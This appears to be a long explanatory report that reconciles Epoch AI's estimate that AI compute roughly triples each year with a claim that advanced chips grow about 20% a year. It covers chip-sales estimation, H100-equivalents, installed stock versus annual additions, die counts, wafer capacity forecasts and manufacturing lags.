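# Growth in global AI compute and the slow expansion of advanced chip manufacturing

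## The two growth figures and how an AI chip is made

AI compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Almost all of it comes from AI accelerators, which are chip packages built for the parallel arithmetic these models need. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), and TSMC of Taiwan had manufactured nearly all of them.

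The claim that the AI compute available worldwide roughly triples each year is hard to reconcile with the claim that the number of advanced chips in operation grows by only about 20% a year.

The tripling figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It uses financial filings, company disclosures and analyst reports to estimate how many accelerators each designer sells. From those sales, it estimates that computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7× to 4.1×). Growth has been slower recently. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, units equal to one Nvidia H100, an accelerator from 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as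 about 2.5 of these units, and Google's small TPU v5e as about 0.2.

The 20% figure has no named source, dataset or definition, and it cannot be tested without a definition. "Advanced chips in operation" might mean the accelerators now running in data centres. It might also include every chip from a leading production line, including the processors that Apple and Qualcomm order, since Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components lists both firms among the other buyers of that output. Or the phrase might refer loosely to factory output, which the industry counts in silicon wafers. These quantities need not grow at the same rate. Epoch AI's estimates imply that output of the most advanced wafers rose by about half between 2024 and 2025, and a calculator for a Stanford course sets growth in chip production at 45% a year. Neither number measures chips in operation, so neither refutes the 20%, but both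 are more than twice as high, so the choice of definition could change the figure considerably.

### Why the figures seem to conflict, and who cares

If both figures describe the same machines and hold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, compute would rise 81-fold while the number of chips roughly doubled. The average chip in 2030 would then have to be about 39 times as powerful as the average chip today, which requires performance per chip to grow 2.5× a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015, or between six and seven times over four years. Combined with 1.2× annual growth in the number of chips, that rate would increase compute by about 1.9× a year, well short of tripling. Either something else is growing too, or the two figures measure different things.

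Forecasters of AI progress care which it is, because developers can train and run models only on chips that exist. Demand for inference, the running of trained models, already seems to be outgrowing capacity. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI modelled how many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) the world's newest Nvidia accelerators could produce, and found that capacity was growing about 3.4× a year for a model of fixed size. Demand seems to be growing about 10× a year, judging by the number of tokens that Google and other providers process. Epoch AI calls its demand estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind those tokens are. Capacity for some kinds of work may also be rising faster than raw compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed a newer result in which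 capacity for agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks alone, grew 4.6× in a year, still less than half the apparent growth in demand. If the gap is real, access to the best models gets more expensive and many users move to smaller ones.

A second reason concerns how much compute AI progress needs. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Erdil traced their main disagreement to the idea of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding better ways to do AI research on a fixed pool of compute, and each improvement speeds up the next. Patel reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance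 above 50%. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's view can treat chip supply as secondary once this feedback loop has started. If Erdil is right, the loop probably won't start that soon, and compute growth remains one of the main things a forecast has to get right.

### From blueprint to data centre

Designers of an accelerator first set high-level requirements, often drawing on earlier research into better performance. They turn these into a detailed abstract model of the circuit's logic, then use electronic design automation software to translate the model into a physical blueprint. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that designers license some ready-made components from vendors and repeat the whole process several times. The main designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Google works with Broadcom on its TPUs, and Amazon's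 chip unit, Annapurna Labs, has had support from Marvell and Alchip. These partnerships help analysts count chips. Google does not sell its TPUs the way Nvidia sells GPUs, so Epoch AI's TPU estimates follow Broadcom's financial quarters.

All of these designers except Huawei send their blueprints to TSMC. (US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and its Ascend accelerators, roughly 6% of the chips sold in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain.) TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on wafers, silicon discs 300 mm across that each carry many chips. For the finest layers it needs EUV tools, lithography machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to print features smaller than a virus. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only firm that makes them, and one it built for an Intel factory weighs 165 tons.

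A node is a generation of this manufacturing process, with a label such as 5 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area, but the labels are closer to product names than to measurements. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for instance, use a process from TSMC's 5 nm family that TSMC markets as 4 nm. Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 are also 5 nm chips, while AMD's MI350 and Google's TPU v7 use 3 nm.

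"Advanced node" is an even looser term. Some sources define it as 7 nm and below, others as 5 nm and below. Analysts often put TSMC's share of the world's advanced capacity at about 90%, but Epoch AI warns in the *Methodology* for its chip components data that this share may include 7 nm lines. Epoch's own counts cover 5 nm and below, so it runs its model with TSMC shares from 85% to 95%.

After TSMC finishes a wafer, it tests the chips and cuts them apart. Each working piece is a logic die, the part of the accelerator that does the calculating. Accelerator dies are large, so one wafer yields only dozens of usable ones. Epoch AI's central price estimates are $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer and $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer.

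High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, comes from other firms, with SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron making nearly all of it. It consists of stacked DRAM chips placed beside the logic die to supply it with data, and it is the most expensive component of the accelerator. Inference, when a model writes answers, shows most clearly why fast memory is worth the price. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that define it. Stored at half a byte each, they fill 500 GB. At each step of inference, the accelerators generate one token for each user and have to read those parameters from HBM again, which takes a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 accelerators about 0.9 milliseconds. Epoch AI found that memory speed, rather than arithmetic, is the limit at this stage, so a faster logic die with the same HBM would help little.

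TSMC joins the two parts in a packaging process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. It mounts logic dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring that carries data between them, and fixes the assembly to a substrate. A failed package can ruin good dies and memory. Analysts measure both CoWoS and logic factory capacity in wafers per month, but the two figures can't be added together because a CoWoS wafer is a packaging wafer. "Chip" is also ambiguous. A Blackwell package, which a buyer would count as one accelerator, contains two large logic dies that someone counting silicon would call two chips.

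Finished accelerators go into servers along with ordinary processors, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this assembly. In Nvidia's NVL72 design, 72 accelerators share one rack and work as a unit. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold enough GB200 and GB300 accelerators to fill about 48,000 such racks.

The racks then need a building and a power supply. One accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so the accelerators in a single NVL72 rack draw more than 70 kilowatts, excluding cooling. Google and Amazon install their own chips in their own data centres. The largest AI data centre at present is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity in the tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Accelerators without a grid connection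 sit unused in warehouses, which is one reason Epoch AI cautions that its sales figures do not show how many chips are in use.

### How long the steps take

An AI chip takes months to produce, and the inputs are needed at different times. In its analysis of supply constraints, Epoch AI assumes that TSMC fabricates the logic dies about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The HBM has to be on hand when packaging starts, so it must be taken from supply at least 8 weeks before shipment. For an accelerator that ships on December 31, TSMC would fabricate the logic dies in early September and package them in early November.

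These figures are approximate, and Epoch AI uses more than one value for logic. The *Methodology* gives 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, and the *FAQ* gives 12. They probably differ partly because they start at different points, since the 10 weeks run from the day TSMC completes the wafer. Epoch AI describes 1 to 4 weeks of testing and cutting after that, then about 8 weeks of packaging, assembly and more testing, which is consistent with the 10-week figure. The packaging lag is about 8 weeks in all three versions.

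The computing power sold is growing 2.5× a year, or about a third every 16 weeks, so a difference of a few weeks matters. A forecaster who compares this quarter's accelerators with this quarter's wafers is comparing different stages of that growth. Epoch AI therefore compares the accelerators of 2025 with logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. All of these lags are for factories that already exist.

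### The order of work

Testing the two growth figures starts with measuring compute in H100-equivalents. The installed stock, which is everything in existence at a given date, has to be kept separate from annual additions, which are what designers newly sold or delivered in a year, because one can triple without the other tripling. The next step is to count accelerators and the wafers used to make them, stating the node cut-off each time. Both sets of numbers are needed to separate the causes of compute growth, such as more wafers, a larger AI share of those wafers, or more computing power from each wafer.

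The count does not show what limits production. Epoch AI notes in its *AI chip components documentation* that two accelerators can need very different amounts of memory, packaging and logic wafers, depending on their size and configuration. The fourth task is therefore to find the limiting input, which is the component or machine whose supply determines how many accelerators the industry can make in a given period. The last task is to project future growth. A cause of past growth can run out. For example, AI's share of wafers must stop rising as it nears 100%. After that, compute can grow only through a larger supply of the limiting input or more computing power from each unit of it.

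## How to measure the growth of AI compute

The most direct way to measure the world's AI compute would be to list the data centres that hold it and add up their capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) took this approach, using public data on more than 500 large systems. Judging by chip sales, the list covered only 10–20% of existing capacity. It left out systems with less than 1% of the leading system's performance, and owners don't publish details of everything they build. Epoch AI instead starts with chip designers' revenue.

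### From revenue to chips

Dividing a designer's revenue from a chip by the chip's average price gives the number sold. Designers rarely publish either figure, so most of the work is estimating them. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI makes these estimates. The method works best for Nvidia, whose chips supply more than 60% of the compute that Epoch AI counts.

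Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and splits it into compute and networking. Compute revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, then divides the rest among chip models using Nvidia's earnings commentary. In the spring of 2025, for instance, Nvidia said its Blackwell generation made up "nearly 70%" of data-centre compute revenue.

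Prices are harder to estimate. Analysts estimate that a rack of 72 GB200 accelerators costs $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per accelerator, but part of that money pays for networking and for parts that other firms supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a B200 alone would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 and says the width of this range is partly a matter of judgement.

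Nearly every input is a range, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each input from its range and calculates the number of chips. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results is the uncertainty interval. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's table lists about $23 billion of spending on Nvidia's B300 at roughly $43,000 per chip. The resulting estimate is 541,000 chips, with an interval from 461,000 to 638,000.

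Outsiders have had one good chance to check these numbers against Nvidia's own. In late 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper accelerators (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. He counted each of the two logic dies in a Blackwell package as a separate GPU, so the usual count would be 3 million. Epoch AI's model produced 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. If Huang's counts are exact, Epoch AI overestimated the weaker chips and underestimated the stronger ones, and its world total is about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5%, too low. The Hopper match is less impressive than it looks. When You and colleagues fixed a bug in their price assumptions in January 2026, the Hopper count rose above Nvidia's figure, and they raised the assumed prices slightly to bring it back down.

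Estimating the number of Google's chips takes more steps, because Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom and doesn't disclose how many. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year and said that custom accelerators made up around 65% of it in one quarter. That suggests about $13 billion from custom accelerators for the year, of which Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU from its production cost and an estimate of Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin, $2,500 at 60% and about $2,860 at 65%, so the margin alone can change the estimated chip count by some 40%.

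The mix of chip models matters even more for compute. In January 2026, Epoch AI decided after talking to experts that Google switches its production to new TPUs faster than it had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated computing power by 36%.

The other three designers disclose less about their sales. AMD reports its accelerator sales together with those of ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI has to estimate the accelerators' share, and its estimates for different quarters of 2025 range from 25% to 53%. For Huawei, it combines the estimates of outside analysts, who disagree widely. Amazon discloses no chip sales, since it makes Trainium for its own data centres. Satellite images and company statements suggest that two Amazon campuses built for Anthropic hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI assumes that these are about half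 of the total. It has the least confidence in this estimate and the most in its estimate for Nvidia. In most of its intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of totals. If Epoch AI's price estimate for every Nvidia chip is 10% too high, its chip count is too low by about the same proportion every year, and the growth rate doesn't change. An error that changes over time does distort the growth rate, such as a price estimate that is right for Hopper chips but too high for Blackwell.

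The dataset also has gaps. It covers Nvidia from the start of 2022, Google from late 2022, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards, although some researchers use them for AI, and treats sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, as zero.

### Three growth rates

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the 541,000 B300s sold in the third quarter of 2025 come to 1.37 million H100-equivalents. All the chips in Epoch's data for that quarter add up to about 3.9 million H100-equivalents.

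Epoch AI's best-known growth estimate, 3.3× a year since 2022, comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of these quarterly totals. Epoch AI describes the result as growth in total computing capacity, but the totals are quarterly sales, which measure the capacity added each quarter. The 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1× reflects how far the quarters scatter around the line, but not the uncertainty about prices and product mix in each quarter's estimate.

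The measured growth rate also depends on which chip designers the data cover. Epoch AI says that the three designers who enter the data in 2024 made up less than 10% of chip production early that year, and expects their entry to have little effect on the growth rate. In the version of its table from late January 2026, however, they account for about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. Part of that share is an artefact, because Epoch AI spreads Amazon's 2024 deliveries evenly over the year even though Trainium2 became available only towards the end. A line fitted to that table from the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 rises about 3.9× a year, or just over 3.5× with Nvidia and Google alone. Both rates fall inside the published interval, so the claim that computing power triples each year still holds, but the second digit of the published rate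 means little.

A bigger problem is that the growth rate has changed. Designers sold about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 in the last quarter of 2023, nearly six times as many. Epoch AI links that surge to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the arrival of the H100. Since 2024, growth has slowed to 2.5× a year, which means a doubling every 9 months instead of the 7 months implied by 3.3×. The 3.3× figure averages the surge with the slower growth that followed, so 2.5× is the better figure for a forecast that starts today.

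It is less clear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further deceleration since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown might also reflect a lull between products, since Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had booked no revenue from it by the quarter that ended in July 2026. New generations make quarterly figures volatile. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, as production moved to stronger chips. Google's quarterly total a year earlier was about 0.8 million, so TPU compute grew about 2.5× over the year, including that jump.

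Spending data offer a rough check on estimates of how fast additions to AI compute are growing. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the gain in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. Together, these figures imply that additions are growing about 2.5× a year (1.7 × 1.49). The agreement is partly luck, because capital spending also pays for buildings and power equipment, and because the performance figure uses much of the same sales data. Still, growth of 4× a year would now require far more spending or far cheaper chips than anyone has reported.

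Two other growth rates are easy to confuse with these. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, which is possible because developers also put more chips into each run and train for longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every 9 months. That happens to match the current rate for chip sales, but it describes only the biggest systems.

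### Why the stock and the additions grow at different rates

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also estimates that the installed stock tripled in 2025, while additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. Both can be true, as a simple example shows. Suppose an industry starts with no compute, adds one unit in its first year, and then adds 2.5 times as much each year as the year before.

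| Year | Additions | Stock at year end | Growth in additions | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5× | 3.5× |
| 3 | 6.25 | 9.75 | 2.5× | 2.8× |
| 4 | 15.6 | 25.4 | 2.5× | 2.6× |

Each year, the stock grows by a factor of one plus the ratio of additions to the old stock. In the second year the ratio is 2.5, because the old stock is only one unit and 2.5 units are added. By the fourth year the old stock contains three years of additions, and the ratio has fallen to 1.6. As long as additions keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's annual growth keeps falling towards 2.5× without going below it.

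The real industry has followed a similar path. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2023 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024, a 4.4-fold increase. Counting only Nvidia and Google, the designers covered in both years, the increase is 3.6-fold. By the end of 2025 the total had roughly tripled again, to about 20 million. A slowdown in additions takes time to show up in the stock, so a report that "AI compute tripled last year" can be accurate well after growth in new supply has dropped below that rate.

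The figure of 20 million for the end of 2025 is the latest world total in Epoch AI's analyses. It replaces the "more than 15 million" from *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the January 2026 launch announcement that many articles still quote. The total today must be much higher. Around 13 million were added in 2025. If the trend holds and 2026 brings 2.5 times as many, the stock will end the year at a little over 50 million, about 2.6 times its size a year earlier.

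The compute added each year is the right measure to compare with factory output, because the total stock also includes the output of every earlier year. Comparing a tripling stock with wafer output that grows 20% a year makes the gap look wider than it is.

### What the choice of unit hides

An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed at one level of numerical precision. Computers can store the numbers inside a model in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers allow more operations per second but are less accurate. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes the major labs now use this format widely for both training and inference. The choice usually matters little, because halving the bits roughly doubles the speed of most chips, so the ratio between two chips' speeds stays about the same.

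Nvidia's B200 and B300 count the same because they have the same 8-bit rating. In Epoch AI's specifications for full racks, however, the B300 version performs 50% more operations per second at 4 bits and has 54% more high-bandwidth memory. Buyers pay perhaps 10% to 20% more for it. A count based on 8-bit ratings therefore leaves out capacity that the industry gained when the B300 overtook the B200 in late 2025. For some chips, the 8-bit rating is also a guess. Huawei has published none for its Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI assumes that it is about double the 16-bit figure.

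The unit also leaves out memory. Arithmetic speed limits inference only during prefill, the first stage, when the accelerator processes the user's whole input at once. While the accelerator generates the answer, the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves out of memory. For every token, it must read both the model's parameters and the KV cache, which stores data about the conversation so far. Operators can serve many users together so that they share each read of the parameters, but each user adds another cache to read.

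The useful output of an H100-equivalent therefore depends on the job. Epoch AI estimated that the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 accelerators sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second when each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of long agentic work, the same chips could produce 500 million per second, one-fortieth as many. Real systems also fall short of their specifications. Epoch AI's model best fit 111 benchmark runs with chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth.

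For agents, the amount of memory can matter as much as its speed. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that the standard model of chip performance, which considers only arithmetic and bandwidth, misses cases where an accelerator uses little of either because its memory is full. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, says that long conversations fill the high-bandwidth memory with cached data, so operators have to move some of it to slower memory or to disk.

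These limits help explain the 4.6× growth in agentic inference capacity that Jason Li of Epoch AI reported in November 2026. Li built an Inference Performance Index, which compares accelerators by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, and applied it to the sales data. Over the same year, according to Epoch AI, 8-bit compute grew only 2.6×, so agentic capacity per H100-equivalent rose by about 77%. The newest systems have much more memory and connect more chips closely together, which the 8-bit rating doesn't measure.

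A benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis showed far larger gaps between individual systems. It measured how many AI agents a system can serve per megawatt of power while giving each one at least 20 tokens per second. Forkast reports that a rack of 72 GB300 accelerators served about 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Nvidia's older H200, although the newer chip is rated for only about 26% more 8-bit arithmetic per watt. The rack also served about 26 times as many per megawatt as a server with eight AMD MI355X accelerators, although each MI355X has nearly the same H100-equivalent value and the same rated power as a B300. Artificial Analysis set up the AMD server itself, without tuning by AMD, so that gap probably overstates the difference in hardware. Even a much smaller gap would be a problem for H100-equivalents, which count the two chips as nearly equal.

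H100-equivalents still suit training and prefill, where arithmetic is the main limit, and no other unit has a comparable record going back to 2022. But the 2.5× rate will probably be too low for forecasting how many agents the world can run, as long as each new generation improves memory and connections faster than arithmetic. The 4.6× figure is weak evidence for a lasting trend because it covers only one year, during which an unusually different rack design was spreading.

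### Chips that are not running, and chips counted twice

Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. There is little evidence on the length of the delay. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to go from delivery to earning revenue, and late that year it described the time in weeks. Nvidia may also record a sale before the final owner receives the chips, for instance when it sells to a company that builds servers.

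A constant delay between the sale and operation of chips lowers the operating total but not its growth rate. If the delay changes, the growth rate changes too, even if chip manufacturing does not. Suppose the stock of chips sold grows 2.5× in a year. If the delay shrinks from two quarters to one over that year, the operating stock grows 3.1×. If it lengthens from one quarter to two, because buildings or grid connections are late, the operating stock only doubles.

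Adding up the compute of companies instead of counting chips risks double counting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A list of owners would include those chips under SpaceX and a list of users would include them under Anthropic, so adding the two lists together would count them twice. Revenue can also be double counted, because Nvidia sells accelerators to cloud companies, rents some of them back, and then sells access to them as a service. This is one reason to remove cloud income before dividing revenue by a chip price.

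Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that have broken down or that their owners have switched off. This hardly matters for now, because everything in its table from 2022 and 2023 adds up to less than a tenth of the total at the end of 2025. Fast growth means that most of the stock is recent. If additions grow 2.5× a year for long enough, chips more than four years old make up under 3% of everything ever sold. That share is 48% if additions grow only 20% a year, and a forecast then has to include retirements to get the size of the stock right.

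## How to count advanced chips and test the 20% figure

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of advanced chips grew by 15% or by more than 100%, depending on what one counts. The accelerator figures below are sums from Epoch AI's January 2026 table of chip sales. That table is incomplete for the last quarter of 2025, so the sales comparisons use the first nine months of each year. The wafer figures come from a June 2025 forecast by the chip industry's trade association, SEMI (2025).

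| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators sold up to the end of September | 9.2 million | 19.3 million | 111% |
| Accelerators sold from January to September | 5.98 million | 7.68 million | 29% |
| The same, without the weakest chips | 3.40 million | 7.06 million | 108% |
| Logic dies in Nvidia's accelerators, January to September | 2.63 million | 5.34 million | 103% |
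| Wafer capacity at 7 nm and below, per month | 850,000 | 982,000 | 15% |

### Accelerators in operation

Read literally, "advanced chips in operation" means the accelerators now running in data centres. Their number roughly doubled in the year to September 2025, so the 20% figure is far too low on this reading. Missing data exaggerate the growth slightly, but the combined total for Nvidia and Google, the only designers in the table before 2024, also nearly doubled.

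These totals leave out retirements, but retirements can't explain the gap. The five designers sold about 10.2 million accelerators in those twelve months. For the number in operation to have risen by only 20%, owners would have had to retire 8.3 million older ones, about nine in ten of those sold before October 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, many chips from 2023 and earlier are probably still in service.

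Growth in the number of installed chips will not fall to 20% soon either. Suppose sales had stopped growing in September 2025 and stayed at 10.2 million a year. If no chips were retired, the installed number would still rise by 53% in the first year, 34% in the second and 26% in the third. Growth would not slow to about 20% until the fourth year, which ends in September 2029.

### Accelerators sold each year

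Growth in annual sales is closer to the 20% figure. The five designers sold 29% more accelerators in the first nine months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Year-over-year growth slowed from 47% in the first quarter to 23% in the second and 20% in the third, so only the third quarter matches the 20% figure.

That match is mostly a side effect of designers dropping their weakest products. In early 2024 they were selling large numbers of chips with less than a quarter of an H100's computing power. These included Google's TPU v5e, Amazon's first Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Nvidia's H20, a version of Hopper weakened to comply with US export rules for China. Such chips made up 43% of the accelerators sold in the first nine months of 2024, but only 14% of the computing power. A year later they were 8% of the accelerators. Sales of all the stronger chips, the ones most people would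 call advanced, more than doubled over the same period.

The 29% figure also depends on a guess about Amazon. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon added 250,000 first-generation chips in every quarter of 2024 and none in 2025, and labels the estimate "more speculative". Without those chips, total unit growth is 47%. The five designers' combined growth is therefore too uncertain to support a precise figure such as 20% or 29%.

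Nvidia's numbers vary even more. Its sales tripled from 1.29 million accelerators in 2023 to 3.84 million in 2024. In the third quarter of 2025 it sold 1.03 million, 3% fewer than a year earlier, even though Epoch AI's estimate of spending on those chips rose 71%. Unit sales fell because the US government stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025. Sales of that chip dropped from 274,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 17,000 a year later, while sales of Nvidia's other accelerators rose 28%. Spending still rose because customers moved to Blackwell accelerators, which cost far more than Hoppers, and the average price per chip went from about $22,000 to $38,000.

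The 2026 data for Google look similar. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. But the January table lists 781,000 for the third quarter of 2025. Unless Epoch AI has since revised that number, TPU shipments barely grew over the year, while their combined computing power rose about 2.5×.

### What Nvidia means by a chip

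Nvidia's sales grew faster when counted in dies rather than packages. At two dies per Blackwell and one per Hopper, Nvidia sold 5.34 million dies in the first nine months of 2025, up from 2.63 million a year earlier, while the number of packages rose by only 25%. Dies are a better guide to how much factory output Nvidia needs, since each Blackwell die is about as large as a Hopper die. They are harder to compare across companies, because AMD assembles its accelerators from many smaller dies. Still, the 20% figure is as clearly wrong for Nvidia's dies as it is for installed accelerators.

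The distinction matters for a recent forecast by Jensen Huang, who told reporters in Scotland in September 2026 that he expected Nvidia to sell twice as many chips in the coming year. *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year* (Constantin, 2026) relays the remark from Bloomberg and notes that Nvidia's formal guidance is lower. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in August the company forecast revenue growth of 70% for its next fiscal year, which ends in January 2028, and said that demand was growing at 100%. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, attributed the gap to a supply shortage and said that revenue could double without it.

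If Nvidia's revenue grows 70% and it sells twice as many chips, the average price must fall 15%. That would break with recent years, when each new generation cost more. If the average price instead rises 20%, unit sales grow about 42%. For unit sales to grow only 20%, the average price would have to rise 42%. It rose by more than that in the year to the third quarter of 2025, so the guidance alone doesn't rule out 20% growth in packages.

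If Huang is right, his statement rules out the 20% figure, but he may have meant dies, as he did in his 2025 count of Blackwells. If so, a new product with more dies per package could help Nvidia double its "chips" while the number of packages grows much more slowly. He was also forecasting what Nvidia could sell, and Constantin notes that doubling shipments would take capacity that doesn't exist yet. The 70% guidance is probably the safer basis for a revenue forecast, but neither number gives a reliable count of accelerators.

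### Every chip from an advanced production line

"Advanced chips" could also include the phone and laptop processors made on the same production lines. No public dataset counts all of these chips. But AI chips are larger, so fewer fit on a wafer, and as AI takes a rising share of production, the total number of chips probably grows more slowly than the number of wafers.

The number of dies that fit on a wafer is roughly the wafer's area divided by the die's area, minus a correction for the incomplete dies around the edge:

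dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 mm, and S is the area of one die. Before any losses to defects, a wafer holds about 640 phone processors of 100 mm² or about 65 large accelerator dies of 800 mm². Each wafer that moves from phones to AI therefore removes about 640 chips from the world's output and adds about 65.

A hypothetical factory processes 100 wafers in a year, 20 of them for accelerators, and makes about 52,500 chips. The next year it processes 115 wafers, 30 of them for accelerators, and makes about 56,400 chips. Wafer output has grown 15% and the output of accelerator dies 50%, but the total number of chips has grown only 7%.

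The number of such chips in operation may rise faster than that for a while, because factories have made 7 nm chips only since 2018 and new phones are still replacing ones with older processors. A 20% figure is possible, but nobody has published the data to test it. It would also be little use for forecasting AI compute, since almost all the chips counted would be small ones in consumer devices.

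### Wafer capacity

Factory capacity is the best match for the 20% figure. SEMI forecast that capacity at 7 nm and below would rise from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028, an increase it puts at 69%, or about 14% a year. SEMI expected capacity to rise 15% in 2025 and 18% in 2026, to 1.16 million wafers a month, which leaves growth of 10% or 11% a year for 2027 and 2028.

SEMI's announcement also includes growth rates of 33% for 2025 and 21% for 2027, which readers could mistake for growth in advanced capacity. Both appear in a passage about spending on factory equipment, and the 33% conflicts with the 15% growth SEMI gives for capacity in 2025.

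The forecast is now a year and a half old, and SEMI has published no new figure for 7 nm and below, but it has sharply raised its forecasts of equipment spending. In April 2026, SEMI (2026) expected companies to spend $133 billion that year on equipment for all factories that use 300 mm wafers, and $172 billion in 2029. By the third quarter, SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) forecast $149 billion for 2026, and its growth rates imply about $228 billion for 2029.

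The effect on capacity is much smaller so far. SEMI now expects total 300 mm capacity, which includes memory and older chips, to grow 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. In 2025 it forecast 7% a year up to 2028. One extra percentage point is nearly 100,000 wafers a month. If all of those wafers were at 7 nm or below, advanced capacity would grow almost 20% in 2027, about eight percentage points more than SEMI forecast. Memory makers will take some of the increase, since their equipment spending is growing about as fast as everyone else's. Growth in the mid-teens is therefore a better guess for 2027 than the old 10% forecast or a full 20%.

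Capacity is also different from output. A factory with idle machines can process more wafers without adding capacity. If its lines run at 80% of capacity one year and 95% the next, and capacity grows 15%, output grows 37%. This could explain part of the difference between SEMI's 15% for 2025 and the roughly 50% increase in wafer output at 5 nm and below that Epoch AI's estimates imply. The choice of node probably explains more of it.

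### Why the growth rate of a single node misleads

TSMC gave its own growth rates at its 2026 technology symposium, and they are much higher than SEMI's. Capacity for its 2 nm process, N2, and a close relative called A16 is to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. For its 3 nm and 5 nm processes combined, TSMC expects average growth of 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, as Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports. (Packaging capacity is growing faster still.)

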